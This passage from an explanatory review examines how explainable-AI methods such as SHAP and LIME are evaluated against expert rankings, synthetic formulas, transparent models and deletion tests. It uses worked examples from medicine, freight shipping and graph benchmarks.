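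The scores also depend on how the explanation is written. Another prompt told the models to question their own reasoning and describe the questions and answers in three to five sentences. GPT-5.2-Pro's alignment on the emotion task fell from 0.91 to 0.73, probably because the model had less room to mention the cues on the experts' list. Its accuracy barely changed, from 32% to 30%.

The rankings also depend on the scoring model. For surgery, GPT-5.2-Pro's explanations ranked last of the six when GPT-5-mini scored them, second when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did, and first when Qwen2.5-VL did. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the rankings are largely consistent across scoring models. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, a 2026 study of court cases, gives another reason for caution, since its language-model judges reached at best fair agreement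 with a legal expert.

### Who wrote the criteria

To draft the criteria, the team asked OpenAI's language model o3 to search the literature for each task and list what an expert would consider, with citations. They then asked an expert in each field to remove wrong criteria, add missing ones and make sure that colleagues would accept the list. The experts left about 90% of the draft unchanged.

The draft may simply have been good. Most of the sepsis criteria are standard clinical scores and thresholds that any specialist would recognise, and a literature search can find more criteria than one person would remember. The experts also made some real corrections. For example, the cardiac list warns that short runs of rapid heartbeat don't always mean an arrest is coming, which reads like a specialist's addition.

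But an expert who reads a finished list may anchor on it, and approving the listed items is easier than thinking of one that is missing. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) observed such anchoring among crowd workers who saw a language model's suggestions, and left open whether domain experts would be less affected. Some of the T-FIX experts' later comments suggest that they hadn't examined every item closely. When they reviewed the scores, the sepsis experts complained that some explanations used risk factors, which are not diagnostic criteria, yet the first item on the sepsis list is old age, a risk factor. The surgical experts pointed out that a lymph node on their list isn't visible in every image.

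The 90% figure could reflect either a good draft or anchoring. A second expert could write a list without seeing the draft, and the team could then count how many criteria the two lists share. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a text-labelling project, uses a similar safeguard by showing annotators the language model's answers only after they have given their own.

Even a list that experts wrote unaided might not describe how they judge. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) describes an attempt to make a language model score work as particular experts did. In many cases, giving it the experts' stated criteria and reasoning made it less accurate than giving it only their background. The tasks were subjective, so the problem may be smaller in medicine, where many criteria have numerical thresholds.

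### Stated reasons and actual reasons

Havaldar and colleagues treat expert alignment as a third quality of explanations, distinct from plausibility and faithfulness. They define plausibility as seeming reasonable to an average person. An explanation that attributes a patient's sepsis risk to glucose could be plausible in this sense, and faithful if the model used glucose, but still be poorly aligned because clinicians rarely use it. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility more broadly, and under their definition expert alignment is plausibility to a specialist audience.

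It is right to separate alignment from faithfulness, but this limits what a high score can show. The score depends only on the text and the input. A high score would show that a language model "thinks like an expert", in the paper's words, only if the text described how the model reached its answer. In the sepsis example, suppose the glucose reading drove the prediction. If the model left glucose out of its explanation, the explanation would become less faithful, but its score would rise from 0.58 to 0.70.

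*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three leading commercial language models on medical reasoning and found systematic patterns of unfaithfulness in the explanations from all three. Checking that the answer is right doesn't help much in judging whether the explanation is faithful. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which also studied clinical language models, the concepts cited in an explanation often had less influence on correct answers than on incorrect ones.

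Experts who read the explanations themselves can also miss the problem. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, five experts gave mostly favourable ratings to a language model's reasons for its recommendations. But when the researchers reversed the logic of the rules that trigger an alarm, the same model did not detect the change.

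## Formal benchmarks compared with expert judgement

Formal benchmarks compare explanations with a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Researchers get this answer by generating the data from a known formula, using a model simple enough to read, or changing a model's inputs and measuring how its output responds. All three methods have weaknesses, and in some cases an explainer scores better only because it calculates the same quantity that the benchmark uses as the correct answer.

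### Synthetic data from a known formula

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth. The ground truth about the data is the set of features that determine the correct label in the process that produced the data. The ground truth about the model is the set of features that influence its predictions, even if it has learned a spurious pattern. An explainer should match the ground truth about the model, but a formula supplies only the ground truth about the data.

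Amiri, Weber and colleagues, in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, used a formula to decide made-up loan applications. For applicants with a job, it is

score = 8 × (job − 2)² + 3 × credit³ − debt⁴ + 4

The job feature is a whole number from 2 (no job) to 5, while credit and debt are whole numbers from 0 to 3. The bank accepts anyone who scores 32 or more. The researchers trained neural networks on these decisions and used LIME to explain the networks. To create the answer key, they applied LIME's last step, the linear fit, to the formula's own data.

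This only works if the networks learned the formula. Both networks were 100% accurate on the loans, but the researchers had trained them on all the applications, of which there were only 54, so the networks could have memorised them. On a larger dataset about energy use in travel, the network was 82% accurate. Amiri and colleagues gave LIME only cases from this dataset that the network had predicted correctly, but a network can predict correctly without using the formula.

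The data may also be unrealistic. As printed, the formula for applicants without a job adds debt⁴ instead of subtracting it, so heavy debt helps an unemployed person get a loan. The researchers dropped 10 of the 64 possible combinations as unrealistic, which may have removed the worst cases. But a loan officer would have questioned the formula itself.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take their answer key from the trained model instead:

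importance of a part = output for the original input − output with that part removed

One of the datasets consists of silhouettes of artificial birds, whose parts include the wings and tail. The training data include birds with missing parts, so an image with a wing removed resembles images the network has already seen. The method also works for inaccurate models. One model, which classified the birds' outlines as a time series, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of only 0.63, but it still relied on some parts of the outline more than others.

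For tabular data, they used three features between 0 and 1 and a network that learned whether

0.5 × sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 × sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 × sin(πx₃/2)

is greater than 0.6. Here "removing" a feature means lowering it by 0.01. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the network's plain gradient scored 0.98, Integrated Gradients 0.64, KernelSHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

The gradient's success is almost automatic, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature, and the answer key is based on the same effect. Suppose x₁ is 1 and the other two features are 0.5. The three terms are then 0.50, 0.18 and 0.09, which total 0.77. Setting x₁ to 0 would reduce the total to 0.27 and reverse the decision. But the sine curve is flat at its peak, so lowering x₁ by 0.01 changes almost nothing, and x₁ ranks last in the answer key. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients compared each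 case with an input of all zeros, so they would rank x₁ first and score lower as a result. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues list the absence of an external baseline as an advantage of their method, but the method still uses a baseline, which is the same input with one feature lowered by a step.

On the bird silhouettes, the ranking of the methods depended on the score used. LIME had the lowest similarity to the answer key, 0.29, but was the best at separating important regions from random ones, with an area under the curve of 0.93. The gradient had a higher similarity, 0.38, but its area under the curve was 0.50, which is no better than chance. Even with a known correct answer, researchers have to choose how to score agreement with it.

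### Reading the answer from a transparent model

An additive model calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up, so anyone can read the contributions directly. Suppose the diabetes clinic adopts a new made-up model in which risk increases with distance from a BMI of 25:

score = 0.02 × glucose + 0.01 × (BMI − 25)² + 0.01 × age

A 50-year-old with a glucose reading of 130 and a BMI of 20 scores 2.60 + 0.25 + 0.50 = 3.35. In this example, SHAP's comparison group has only two patients, a 30-year-old with a glucose reading of 100 and a BMI of 25, and a 40-year-old with a glucose reading of 140 and a BMI of 35. Their average contributions are 2.40 for glucose, 0.50 for BMI and 0.35 for age.

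| Feature | Exact contribution | SHAP value | SHAP value plus average | LIME slope | LIME slope × patient's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 2.60 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 0.02 | 2.60 |
| BMI | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −2.00 |
| Age | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

(The LIME columns assume that its altered copies are spread evenly around the patient and that the features keep their own units.)

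BMI ranks last by size among the exact contributions but first among both the SHAP values and the LIME slopes. Neither explanation is wrong. A SHAP value is the exact contribution minus the average one, so adding the average back gives the exact contribution in the first column. LIME's slope for BMI is negative because gaining a little weight would lower this thin patient's score, even though BMI adds 0.25 to the score.

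*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) criticises an earlier benchmark for using gradients as the answer key, because a feature can have a negative gradient and a positive contribution, as BMI does in the clinic example. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) adds the averages back to SHAP values and multiplies LIME's slopes by the feature values before scoring. It measures error as cosine distance, which in its usual form (one minus the cosine) is 0 for SHAP and 0.26 for LIME in the same example.

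The exact contributions also depend on how the model is written. The BMI term equals 0.01 × BMI² − 0.5 × BMI + 6.25. If the 6.25 is treated as a constant that belongs to no feature, this patient's BMI contributes −6.00 instead of 0.25, although every prediction stays the same. The SHAP value is −0.25 either way. A fair benchmark would therefore score SHAP against differences from the average and LIME against slopes.

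*To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) converts a SHAP value to a slope by dividing it by the feature's distance from the average. For glucose this gives 0.20 ÷ 10 = 0.02, the same as LIME's slope. For BMI it gives −0.25 ÷ −10 = 0.025, while LIME's slope is −0.10. The signs differ because SHAP describes the curve between the average patient and this one, while LIME describes it near this patient.

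Carmichael and Scheirer found errors of at most 0.003 for SHAP and between 0.06 and 0.95 for LIME on six models of three tabular datasets. SHAP's result follows almost directly from its definition, so it mostly shows that the software works. An observational version of SHAP, which also credits correlated features, did worse than ordinary SHAP, with errors of 0.11 and 0.21 on house prices. On 2,000 synthetic models, every explainer's errors grew with the number of features and interactions.

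Interactions are also hard to score. If a model combines two features in one term, Carmichael and Scheirer compare that term with the sum of the explainer's values for both features. In Lundberg and Lee's sickness score, fever and cough together give 2. SHAP assigns 1 to each symptom, which matches the total, but so would 5 for fever and −3 for cough. An explanation that assigned the whole output to one group containing every feature would also match perfectly. To detect this, the 2021 paper adds a second score for how closely the explainer's groups of features match the model's.

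### Deletion tests

Most models in use are neither synthetic nor transparent, but anyone who can run a model can test an explanation by changing the model's inputs. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard test for images, which masks pixels in the explanation's order of importance, most important first, and records the model's output after each step. If the explanation is right, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so the output should rise quickly.

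An image with many masked pixels may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may be arbitrary. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) calls such inputs the main drawback of common faithfulness tests. Gevaert and colleagues limit the problem by masking at most 15% of the pixels. Another option is to retrain the model on masked images, but they object that the retrained model can learn to use other parts of the image. The test then measures which pixels are informative in the data, not which pixels the original model used.

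Researchers can also train an explainer to do well on the test. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a second network to rank pixels so as to maximize the area under the insertion curve. They tested this explainer, Ra-NEM, against others on four image classifiers, scoring each explainer by its area under the insertion curve minus its area under the deletion curve. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients.

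It is unclear how much of this lead comes from describing the classifiers better and how much from training on the kinds of changes used in the test. Ra-NEM was trained with pixels replaced by zeros, blur or noise, and the test used zeros and blur. It also did best on two other checks. Its explanations changed least when the researchers added slight noise to the image. On one classifier, altering 17% of the input was enough to change the prediction, compared with 24% for RISE, but this check is also a deletion test that uses zeros. Ra-NEM came only fifth on one of the four classifiers.

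Scores also depend on the replacement. On the ConvNeXt classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.47 with zeros and 0.26 with blur. RISE and Integrated Gradients scored lower than Ra-NEM with every replacement, so the order of the three methods was more stable than their scores.

Deletion and insertion curves also rely on the assumption that one ranking can be best however many features are deleted or inserted. Suppose a model's output is 0.6 with glucose alone and 0.5 with any other single feature, but 0.9 with BMI and age together and 0.7 with any pair that includes glucose. Glucose is the best single feature, but the best pair is BMI and age, so no ranking can start with both the best single feature and the best pair. Møller and colleagues concede that the assumption is arguably unrealistic for many models, but point out that anyone who presents a single importance map makes it too.

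Different tests of this kind can contradict one another. Suppose a model gives everyone a 0.2 probability of diabetes, adds 0.6 if either blood glucose or HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over months) is high, and adds 0.1 for anyone over 60. A patient with all three risk factors gets 0.9. One explanation names only glucose and another names only age:

| Explanation | Drop if the model sees only this feature | Drop if this feature is missing |
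|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.1 | 0 |
| Age | 0.6 | 0.1 |

On Carton and colleagues' two measures, glucose scores higher than age on sufficiency, because the prediction barely drops without the other two features, but age scores higher on comprehensiveness, because HbA1c can replace glucose. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur among three common measures of faithfulness. They argue that each measure tests a different claim about the model, and that the word "importance" doesn't specify which claim an explanation makes.

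The disagreement also occurs in practice. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, found that two of its faithfulness metrics did not correlate with the others. Gevaert and colleagues found that results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another, so a method's success on photographs is weak evidence of how it will do on mammograms.

### Freight shipments

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, ran a deletion test on ordinary tabular data. The 5,964 records describe shipments of HIV medicines, test kits and other health supplies in a US aid programme. Four of the 47 features are numbers (quantity, value, unit price and weight), and the rest are yes/no indicators for the destination country and type of product. The team trained logistic regression, three neural networks and two tree-based models to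 predict whether a shipment went by air or by truck or ship. Their average accuracies were between 83.3% and 86.8%.

They first checked their SHAP software on the logistic regression, where a formula gives the exact values, and found errors below 0.000005. Then they replaced the top-ranked features with their averages in the training data:

| Five features replaced | Average change in predicted probability | Predictions that flipped |
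|---|---|---|
| SHAP's top five | 18.3 points | 22.5% |
| LIME's top five | 16.3 points | 17.8% |
| Random five | 4.7 points | 5.2% |

Averages are unrealistic for yes/no features, since they imply a shipment that is about 13% bound for Nigeria. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data, which keeps every indicator at 0 or 1. The changes were 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random features. Random draws can still produce a shipment bound for two countries at once, but the results were similar to those from the first test, which suggests that the unrealistic averages didn't cause the difference.

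This is good evidence that both explainers found features the models used, but weaker evidence that they ranked those features correctly, because random selections are easy to beat here. Five features picked at random from 47 include, on average, only 0.4 of the four numerical ones. A freight planner who had never seen the models might also beat a random selection by putting weight and quantity first.

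Balfaqih and Arief also compared SHAP's rankings between models. The rank correlations over all 47 features were between 0.83 and 0.98, mainly because most features barely mattered in any of the models. But the top fives had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.44, which means that two models typically shared about three of their five most important features, and some pairs shared only one.

The logistic regression and the two smaller networks relied heavily on the destination and type of product, while the largest network and the tree-based models relied more on quantity, price, weight and value. Balfaqih and Arief conclude that the models themselves differ, and the deletion test supports this. An expert ranking would be the same for all six models. If the planner ranked weight and quantity first, the SHAP rankings would probably match the planner's for the tree-based models but not for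 the logistic regression, even though the SHAP values for the logistic regression were almost exactly right.

Retraining also changed the rankings. The top five features had an average Jaccard similarity between training runs of 0.76 to 0.80 for the tree-based models, but 0.38 for one neural network. An explainer's agreement with experts for such a network could depend on which run the researchers tested.

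One shipment of test kits to Nigeria shows why the explainer's definition of importance matters. For most models, SHAP gave the quantity, 7,301, a positive value, meaning that it favoured air, while LIME gave it a negative slope. Both can be right, because the quantity made air more likely than it would be for the average shipment, but a larger quantity would have made air less likely. A planner who knows that large orders tend to go by sea might mark SHAP's sign as wrong.

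### Experts and formal tests compared

| | Synthetic data | Transparent model | Deletion test | Expert ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the explainer with | The formula, or the model's response to a planned change | The model's exact contributions | The model's response to replaced features | What specialists expect to matter |
| Realism | Artificial data | Real data, simple model | Real data and model, altered inputs | Real data and model |
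| Main cost | Designing the data | Building the model | Computing time | Specialists' time |
| Repeatability | High | High | High, if the replacement values stay the same | Depends on the panel and the question |
| Easiest way to game it | Calculate the same quantity as the answer key | Calculate the same quantity as the answer key | Train the explainer on the score | Highlight familiar features whatever the model does |
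| Errors it can miss | Those that occur only with messy real data | Those caused by complex interactions | Wrong signs, and features that can replace one another | Convincing descriptions of a model that works differently |

Experts have the advantage that they can judge actual payments or patients, with all the interactions that a simple formula leaves out. Jakobs and colleagues objected to additive synthetic data because it lacks these interactions. Experts can also notice problems that nobody thought to simulate. For example, if a classifier uses the snow behind a wolf and LIME highlights that snow, LIME passes a deletion test, but it takes someone who knows about wolves to see that the classifier is right for the wrong reason.

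But this is a judgement about the classifier, and it is useful only if LIME described the classifier correctly. Human labels can't establish that, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. Gevaert and colleagues add that user studies are subjective and hard to set up, and that their results may not carry over to other datasets. Results from formal tests may not carry over either, but repeating a deletion test on a new dataset takes some computing time, while an expert panel would have to rate every new case.

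### Both kinds of test on the same explainers

If formal tests and experts ranked explainers in the same order, researchers could use whichever was cheaper. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) compared six explainers on two language networks, BERT and RoBERTa, using film reviews, spoken commands and newsgroup posts. Their expert was GPT-4, which ranked the words that supported each prediction. On samples of 74 to 86 texts, its rankings correlated with one human researcher's at 0.71 to 0.86.

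Shapley values and LIME did best on the deletion tests, and their top words overlapped most with GPT-4's. Two unrelated rankings of six explainers would have the same top two one time in 15. But both methods work by removing or altering words, which gives them an advantage on deletion tests over methods based on gradients or attention.

Much of the overlap with GPT-4 on the reviews and commands could also be due to chance. Shapley values and LIME shared more than 60% of their top four words with GPT-4, but these texts averaged only seven to nine words, so two random sets of four would overlap by roughly half. The two methods again had the highest overlap on the newsgroup posts, which is better evidence because those posts were longer, at 24 to 29 words. Over whole texts, the explainers' rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's.

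Lu and Ma also ran the deletion tests on GPT-4's own word lists. Removing the top words from newsgroup posts lowered BERT's confidence in its prediction by 0.89 with Shapley values, 0.69 with LIME and 0.58 with GPT-4. The other four explainers scored between 0.13 and 0.44. GPT-4 was given only the text and the predicted topic, yet it identified the words BERT relied on better than four methods that had access to BERT. BERT must therefore have relied largely on words that a sensible reader would choose, and expert rankings work only when this is the case. The result also means that passing a deletion test doesn't prove that an explainer used the model.

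The two kinds of test agreed less on images. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) compared people's ratings of explanations with a deletion score called ROAD and found that the two correlated rather weakly. Such results probably depend on the model as much as on the explainers, as they did for Dembinsky and colleagues' networks that relied on a coloured square.

### Language models in place of human evaluators

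In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether multimodal language models, which read both text and images, could replace the people in user studies. They adapted five published studies and ran them with 14 models. The studies measured how well explanations helped people improve a classifier, learn a rule, decide when to rely on a prediction, act on a loan rejection or choose a film. For each study, Kenny and colleagues checked whether the models put the explanations, or the suggested actions, in the same order as the people had.

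The average rank correlation was 0.65. All 14 models had a positive average, and GPT-5 mini had the highest, 0.88. But three of the studies compared only three conditions, and a random order of three has a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time and a perfect one a sixth of the time. In the study on learning a rule, eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly. That is more than the two or three expected by chance, though models trained on similar data aren't independent.

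The clearest failure was in the study on improving a classifier, where two Claude models had a correlation of −0.5 and most models' uncertainty ranges included zero or negative values. The human differences in that study were small, and Kenny and colleagues argue that a substitute is most likely to get the order wrong when differences are small. In a task of classifying short biographies, the language models were so accurate without help that explanations could do little to improve their answers.

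Some tasks also differed from the originals. People in the rule-learning study learned about blood alcohol, but the language models probably already knew the formula, so the researchers gave the models an invented rule with unnamed features. The matching order is therefore evidence about types of explanation in general, not about how people would do on the invented task.

Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to complement human studies, not to replace them. In their data, about 100 responses per model were usually enough to give the same order as the full set, so language models are a cheap way to decide which explanations to try on people. But the models' responses measure how useful an explanation is to a reader. A language model's rating of a SHAP chart as helpful provides no more evidence about the underlying classifier than the same rating from a person.

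### Which test answers which question

Researchers can check whether an explainer's software calculates what it should by running it on a transparent model, as Balfaqih and Arief did. To check whether the explainer identifies the features a particular trained model uses, they can more directly run a deletion test on that model, preferably with more than one kind of replacement. Synthetic data are useful for studying why explainers fail, because researchers can vary one thing at a time, such as the number of interactions, and see whether errors increase.

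An expert ranking is better for checking whether a model relies on sensible features, once another test has shown that the explainer describes the model correctly. Testing whether explanations improve decisions requires an experiment that measures decisions, as in the fraud study.

The question also determines which deletion test to use. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices in which US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The official guidance says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A loan officer's opinion of what ought to matter can't show whether a notice meets this requirement, because the notice must name the feature that led the model to reject the applicant, even if no loan officer would defend using it.

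Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. The reasons can depend on which profile is used. Suppose an applicant has a short credit history and high debts. If the lender compares them with someone who was only just approved, who may also have a short history, the main reason could be debt. If the lender uses the average applicant instead, the main reason could be the short history. The official guidance gives examples of both kinds of comparison and requires neither, so two lenders using the same model and explainer could send the same applicant different reasons.

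## When an expert ranking is a fair test

An expert ranking is a fair test only if it also describes the model. Whether it does depends on the experts, the question they answered and the model itself. The ranking must also be detailed enough, and the experts must finish it before anyone sees an explanation. Researchers can check most of this before they run any explainers.

### Experts who are right and agree

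*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that human judgement can't be the only check on an explainer. An expert may reject a correct explanation because the model uses a statistical pattern that nobody has discovered, or accept an incorrect one because it seems to make sense.

Textbook lists have gaps too. Mehari and colleagues note that sources on heart traces differ slightly, perhaps because a textbook lists enough signs to make a diagnosis rather than every change that comes with the disease. A sign missing from the list can still be a good indicator of the disease, as the T wave is for left bundle branch block.

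Kendall's W measures how closely a panel agrees, but a panel can agree and still be wrong. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) recommends building several reference answers for the same problem and comparing the results on each. For a heart condition, the reference answers could come from two textbooks and a panel of cardiologists. If SHAP beats LIME on one reference answer and loses on another, the result depends on which one is used.

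Researchers can also train one model on only the experts' features and another on all the features. If the first predicts much worse, the experts have left out useful features. For AV block, the textbook's rule on the PR interval was clearly less accurate than the models with all 117 features. If the two models predict equally well, the experts' features are sufficient, but a model trained on all the features may still use other ones.

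### One meaning of importance and the same features

A single feature ranking can't answer every question people have about a model. Haufe and colleagues describe a regulator who wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects a model's decisions, a physician who wants to know whether the model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer who wants to know which features the model never uses.

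*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates two meanings of importance: a feature's influence on the model's decisions and its statistical relation to the outcome. SHAP and LIME measure the first, while experts mostly judge features by their relation to the outcome.

An easy way to check what experts mean by importance is to ask them to rank the features of a model they can read, such as the diabetes clinic's weighted sum, for one patient. A doctor who ranks BMI first because it has the largest weight means by importance roughly what LIME measures. A doctor who ranks glucose first because this patient's reading is far above average means what SHAP measures.

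A feature's name may also suggest something to experts that differs from what the data records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 91% of whom had a recorded heart rate of 0. A 0 meant that nobody had measured the rate or that staff assumed it was normal, and no recorded rate was between 40 and 120. A doctor asked about heart rate thinks of a number that varies from patient to patient, but this column mostly showed whether the rate was abnormal enough to write down. Experts should therefore see how each column was coded, and a few typical values, before they rank it.

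### Features that matter only to the model

A model can need a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may have to correct for age to predict the disease well from blood pressure.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features. Let y be 1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one, and let h be a disturbance that is independent of y. The features are

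x₁ = y + h

x₂ = h

Subtracting the second from the first gives y = x₁ − x₂, so a model that computes x₁ − x₂ is always right. Suppose h is also either 1 or −1, and the four possible kinds of patient are equally common:

| Patient | h | x₁ | x₂ | Model output, x₁ − x₂ | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Ill | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
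| Healthy | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Healthy | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Half of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones have an x₂ of 1, so x₂ alone gives an accuracy of 50%. With x₁ alone, a model can classify the first and last patients but has to guess for the other two, which gives an accuracy of 75%. With both features, the accuracy is 100%.

An expert would rank x₁ first and call x₂ irrelevant. But the average absolute SHAP value is 1 for both features, and for the second patient SHAP gives all the credit to x₂. LIME's slopes, 1 and −1, are also equal in size. Shuffling x₂ lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 75%, so permutation importance also rates x₂ as important. Scoring these three explainers against the expert's ranking would penalize them even though they describe the model correctly.

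Wilming and colleagues derived exact formulas for a noisier version of the example. SHAP, LIME, permutation importance, Integrated Gradients and a simple deletion test all gave some importance to the suppressor. The suppressor's weight in the model could be more than twice that of the informative feature.

A few methods gave the suppressor no importance. One of them, Pattern, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the table, this covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Pattern's ranking would therefore match the expert's perfectly, but someone who read only that ranking would not learn that the model fails without x₂.

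Haufe and colleagues instead hold that no feature should count as important unless it is statistically related to the outcome, because people who see a feature highlighted assume that it is. SHAP and LIME fail this standard, and so do deletion tests, since they reward explainers for highlighting suppressors. The requirement makes sense for someone looking for the causes of a disease, but not for someone who wants to know what a model's output depends on, because changing x₂ always changes the output.

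They also point out that changing h itself would not change the output, because x₁ and x₂ would rise or fall by the same amount and the two changes would cancel. Similarly, a patient's blood pressure changes with age, so a model that corrects for age may give the same answer as the patient gets older. Such a model's output changes if someone edits only the age column, but not if the patient actually ages. The same could be true of sex or race in a hiring model, where a large weight may mean that the model is removing the attribute's effect on another feature.

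To find suppressors, researchers can compare how well each feature predicts the outcome by itself with how much the model's accuracy falls when they shuffle it. A feature that predicts nothing alone but lowers accuracy when shuffled is either a suppressor or part of an interaction, and experts will probably leave it out. It may help to ask experts which features they need to interpret the others. A doctor who says that age has nothing to do with the disease may still say that she needs to know it to judge a blood pressure reading.

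### Stand-ins and equally accurate models

Near-duplicate features can make an explanation disagree with the experts even when the experts are right. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) explains that SHAP, LIME and similar methods may split importance among features that carry the same information. In the diabetes clinic, SHAP values averaged over two patients were 0.42 for glucose and 0.40 for BMI. Suppose the clinic stored each glucose reading in two identical columns and the model gave each column half the weight. Each column would then average 0.21 and BMI would rank first, although the model's predictions would stay the same.

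Duplicates also let equally accurate models use different features. If blood glucose and HbA1c predict diabetes about equally well, one model may use only glucose, another only HbA1c, and a third both. An expert ranking with glucose at the top fits the first model but not the second, and comparing their accuracy wouldn't reveal this. In the freight study, the top five features differed between models in much the same way.

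Researchers can check whether an expert ranking is a fair test by training several models, measuring what each one relies on, and comparing every result with the ranking. If the models differ widely, the agreement score will depend heavily on which model the researchers happened to explain.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Data can also contain shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the outcome for a reason that won't hold when someone uses the model. Caruana and colleagues describe a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the methods learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

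The rule was correct for the patients in the data. Hospitals usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that a smaller share of them died than in the general population. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher, so using a model with this rule to decide whom to send home could have led to deaths.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they reached an area under the curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still decided not to use them on patients. They assumed the networks had learned that asthma lowers risk, but were more worried about similar rules they had no way of finding. The logistic regression had learned the same rule about asthma, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

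Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable additive model on one of the project's datasets. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with lung disease or past chest pain also got earlier and more aggressive care.

Any faithful explanation of these models had to contradict the doctors about asthma. An expert-ranking test might not have detected the disagreement if its score ignored whether a feature raises or lowers the risk, because doctors would rank asthma high for raising it and an explainer might rank asthma high for lowering it.

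Whether the model is wrong depends on its purpose. In the slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, which includes intensive care for people with asthma.

Before ranking features, experts can list the conditions that lead to special treatment. Any of these conditions may have the opposite sign in the data from the one in a textbook. If one does in the explanation too, the reason is more likely to be that the model learned the effects of a hospital's treatment practices than that the explainer is faulty.

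### When the model needs less than the full answer

Even people who write the rule that generates the data can be wrong about what a correct explanation is. Researchers who study neural networks for graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds, often generate random graphs and add a small shape to some of them. A common choice is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. An explanation method passes the test if it highlights the house.

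Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, object that the network may not have used the planted shape. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their reasons, one of which is that a network can treat one class as the default. *DT+GNN* (2022) gives an example in which a readable network had to tell houses from cycles (rings of nodes). It learned only what a house looks like and called everything else a cycle. Nothing about the cycle itself led to that answer, so an explainer that highlighted the cycle would match the answer key but misdescribe the network.

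A second reason is that part of the shape may be enough to predict the label. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone predicted it almost as well as the whole house. If the network uses only the triangle, a faithful explainer will leave out the rest of the house.

Expert lists can leave out features that a model uses and include features that it doesn't need. Cardiology textbooks list signs of disease but not of a healthy heart, so there is nothing to compare with an explanation of why a model called someone healthy. The list for left bundle branch block has 14 signs, but the models probably needed little beyond QRS duration.

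Researchers can look for the smallest set of expert features that still gives full accuracy. If three of fourteen are enough, an explainer that finds only those three may have found everything the model uses. It also makes sense to score explanations for patients who have the disease separately from explanations for those who don't.

Faber and colleagues also built three benchmarks to avoid these problems. None of the explainers they tested did well on all three. A low score on these benchmarks counts more against an explainer, because the network has fewer ways to reach the right answer without using the planted evidence.

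### A ranking detailed enough to separate explainers

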